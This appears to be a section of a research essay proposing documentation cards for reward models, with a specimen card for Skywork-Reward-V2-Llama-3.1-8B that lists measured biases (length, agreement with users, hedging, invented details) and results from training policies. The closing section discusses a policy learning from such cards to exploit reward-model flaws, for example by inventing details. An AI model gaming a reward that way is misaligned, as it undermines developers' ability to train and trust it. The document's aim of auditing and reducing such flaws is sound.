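Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing a correction at several strengths if it makes the policy worse, and publishing the results. If half the correction improves the policy but the full correction harms it, the developer has overcorrected and can use the weaker version. If every strength does harm, the correction is probably removing something useful.

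### Why the card needs results from two policies

The argument for testing on policies is based on a proof by Lamparth and colleagues. They show that the same fix to the same reward model can succeed or fail depending on the reference policy, even when every result on a fixed test set is the same.

In an example adapted from their proof, a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, but only quality matters. The developer then removes length from the sum. Length may be correlated with confidence and quality in the reference policy's answers, so when optimisation stops pushing length up, it also stops indirectly pushing up the features that increase with length. In this simple model, with β = 1, removing length changes each feature by minus its correlation with length.

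| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the reference policy. Adding questions to the test set would not help, since the reward model would give the same scores in all four cases.

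Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference policies that descend from different base models. The card should report each policy's results separately, because an average could hide a success with one and a failure with the other. A developer can optimize the policies against the reward model with best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it can reveal only exploits that the policy already produces. The measure of the policy's correctness should be independent of the reward model, or it may share the reward model's biases.

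### A specimen card

The following card is for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It draws on published papers and Skywork's own card for the V2 series, but Skywork did not issue it. "Not tested" means that the papers used here contain no such test, though Skywork may have run one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with test results published in 2026 |
| Intended uses | General use, according to Skywork |
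| Unsuitable uses (inferred from the results below) | Comparing scores across prompts; checking facts when the user has stated a view; scoring answers that express uncertainty |
| Preference data | 26 million pairs in the V2 series; people and language models curated them |
| Length gap in the data | Not stated on Skywork's card |
| Length bias, mathematics | Padding lowers the score. On GSM8K, the model ranks the correct solution first 75.2% of the time when it is concise and 67.7% when it is padded (Fein and colleagues) |
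| Length and score, general requests | Scores rise slightly with length. Within-prompt correlation +0.134 on AlpacaEval, 512 prompts with 64 answers each (Fein and colleagues) |
| Length and score, pooled | +0.267 on RewardBench 2, interval 0.247 to 0.289 (Fein and colleagues) |
| Human baseline for length | Not tested |
| Agreement bias, factual questions | Regressive 30.8% (±0.8 points), progressive 89.3% (±0.6 points), on questions from four datasets that the model ranks correctly without a suggestion (Fein and colleagues) |
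| Flattery and moral approval | Not tested |
| Hedging | Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer lowers accuracy by 27.1 points on average (Fein and colleagues) |
| Order of options in the prompt | Accuracy differs by 24.3 points on mathematics, depending on whether the correct option comes first or last, and by at most 3.1 points on three other datasets (Fein and colleagues) |
| Invented details | Raise the score by 2.52 points on average (Wang and colleagues) |
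| Third-party fix: removing the direction that represents length | Accuracy with padded solutions rises from 67.7% to 69.8%, which is not a significant change; RewardBench 2 score 89.4% before and 89.5% after (Fein and colleagues). Effect on agreement: not tested |
| Standard deviation of scores | Not stated |
| Best-of-64 | With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 68.3% of the chosen GSM8K answers are correct (Fein and colleagues). Confidence and sycophancy of the chosen answers: not tested |
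| Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only; results in the next table (Lamparth and colleagues) |
| Policy of a different lineage | Not tested |

For the last part of the card, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy on this reward model's scores, with and without a length penalty. Each column for a trained policy shows the average of four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | Penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens |
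|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 170 (161–179) |
| Correct on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 41% (29–52) |
| Correct on MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 62% (60–63) |
| Average confidence the policy states in its answers | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 84% (82–85) |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objects | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 60% (54–66) |

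The card should warn that a length penalty can make a policy trained on this reward model less accurate and more confident. The hedging result suggests this may be because expressions of doubt add words and this reward model already scores them lower, so the penalty and the reward model both push the policy to drop them. Lamparth and colleagues propose this explanation but didn't test it directly. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the interval for accuracy on TriviaQA runs from 29% to 52%. With half the penalty, average accuracy was 52%, which is not clearly lower than without a penalty.

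The column without a penalty is weak evidence that length bias is harmless in this model. Answers grew by only 12 tokens on average, but the training setup cut them off at 256 tokens, so they had little room to grow. The rate of abandoned answers hardly differed between the trained policies, but it was already high before training, and Lamparth and colleagues note that this left little room for an increase.

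Filling in the card also showed something easy to miss in the papers, that both policies belong to the Llama 3.2 family and the reward model is built on Llama 3.1. The results therefore provide little evidence about policies from other families, where Malik and colleagues found that some high-scoring reward models did badly.

The published figures have two smaller problems. Fein and colleagues give the pooled correlation after the length fix as 0.305, but their interval of 0.256 to 0.298 doesn't contain that value, so the card omits it. The agreement rates also need a count of the questions they are based on. The four datasets contain 27,315 test questions, and the width of the intervals suggests that roughly 12,000 passed the filter. If so, the rates cover less than half of the questions, and probably the easier ones.

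### Is it too expensive?

Mamirov and colleagues name cost as one reason documentation is poor, since thorough work needs people to run safety tests and to track data and versions. For the minimum card, the computing cost is small. A reasonable set of tests would be:

- 1,000 mathematics problems with three solutions each, for length bias (3,000 scores)
- 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four versions: neutral, wrong suggestion, right suggestion and irrelevant remark (16,000 scores)
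- 500 general prompts with 64 answers each, for the within-prompt correlation (32,000 scores)

At about 400 tokens each, a reward model with 8 billion parameters could compute these 51,000 scores in roughly an hour on one data-centre GPU. Writing the answers takes longer, but a small language model can do it, and developers can reuse the answers for later versions. With 1,000 questions, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin is wider for agreement because of the filter.

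The full card costs more, though perhaps less than developers expect. Lamparth and colleagues ran their experiments on a single rented GPU or through paid access to other companies' models. Each of their twelve training runs lasted 600 steps and, judging by the published settings, used about 2,400 answers. Training two policies four times each would take eight such runs, or sixteen to compare results with and without a fix. Runs this short can miss exploits that appear later, so the card should give their length.

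Human judgements may be the most expensive part of the card, since even 100 pairs with three judges each leave a margin of error of about 10 points. A small team could reasonably publish the minimum card and mark the human baseline "not tested".

### Do the results apply to anyone else's policy?

The proof about reference policies also supports an objection to the full card. If the outcome depends on the policy, results for two policies can't guarantee the outcome for a third.

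This is correct, and a developer shouldn't present the results as a guarantee, but they are still useful. A failure with either policy is a warning about what to check, as with overconfidence in the specimen. If the two policies react differently, users learn that they can't rely on anyone else's result. The developer can also publish the test scripts so users can repeat the measurements on their own policy before a long training run.

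The results of the scoring tests depend less on the policy being trained. If a reward model prefers a wrong answer because the user suggested it, that is an error whichever policy wrote the answer. The policy does affect how often such answers appear, and so how much the error matters in training.

### Won't developers tune their models to the tests?

Training a reward model to stop penalising padded solutions makes it better if the improvement carries over to new problems. The danger is that tuning improves only the published statistic.

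A pooled figure has already hidden a length bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length over all prompts together and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the pooled length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But for Skywork-Llama-8B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.134 to −0.065 on general requests and rose from +0.022 to +0.112 on mathematics. A developer who published only the pooled figure would have reported a success and left out the new bias that the correction created in mathematics.

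Requiring several statistics makes it harder to tune a reward model to the test, and so does testing on new questions. Keeping those questions private conflicts somewhat with the advice of Mitchell and colleagues, who want evaluation data to be public so that others can check the results. One compromise is to publish the method and a sample of the pairs, and have an outside group keep a second set private. A large gap between the results on the two sets would suggest that the model was tuned to the public one.

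A dishonest developer could still choose flattering tests. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they also recommend outside audits. Specific claims at least make an audit easier, because an outsider can try to reproduce "67.7% on padded solutions" but would struggle to test "may favour longer answers".

### Could publishing the flaws make them worse?

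Language models learn from internet text, which could include reward-model cards. A policy might learn from a card that a certain reward model overrates invented details, and then invent details during training to get a higher score. A more precise card would make this easier.

The risk is a reason for developers to publish carefully, but a weak reason for secrecy. The test results in the specimen were already public in research papers, so leaving them off a card would hide them mainly from people who don't read those papers. A policy can also learn to exploit a flaw during training even if its training data never described that flaw. A description could still speed this up, or lead the policy to exploits it would rarely have found by chance.

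Developers can reduce the risk with little effort. They can publish rates and descriptions on the card and share the full set of high-scoring bad answers only with researchers who ask. They can also put a unique marker string in each card so that anyone assembling training data can filter the card out. This filtering matters most for a policy that will later be trained on the same reward model's scores.
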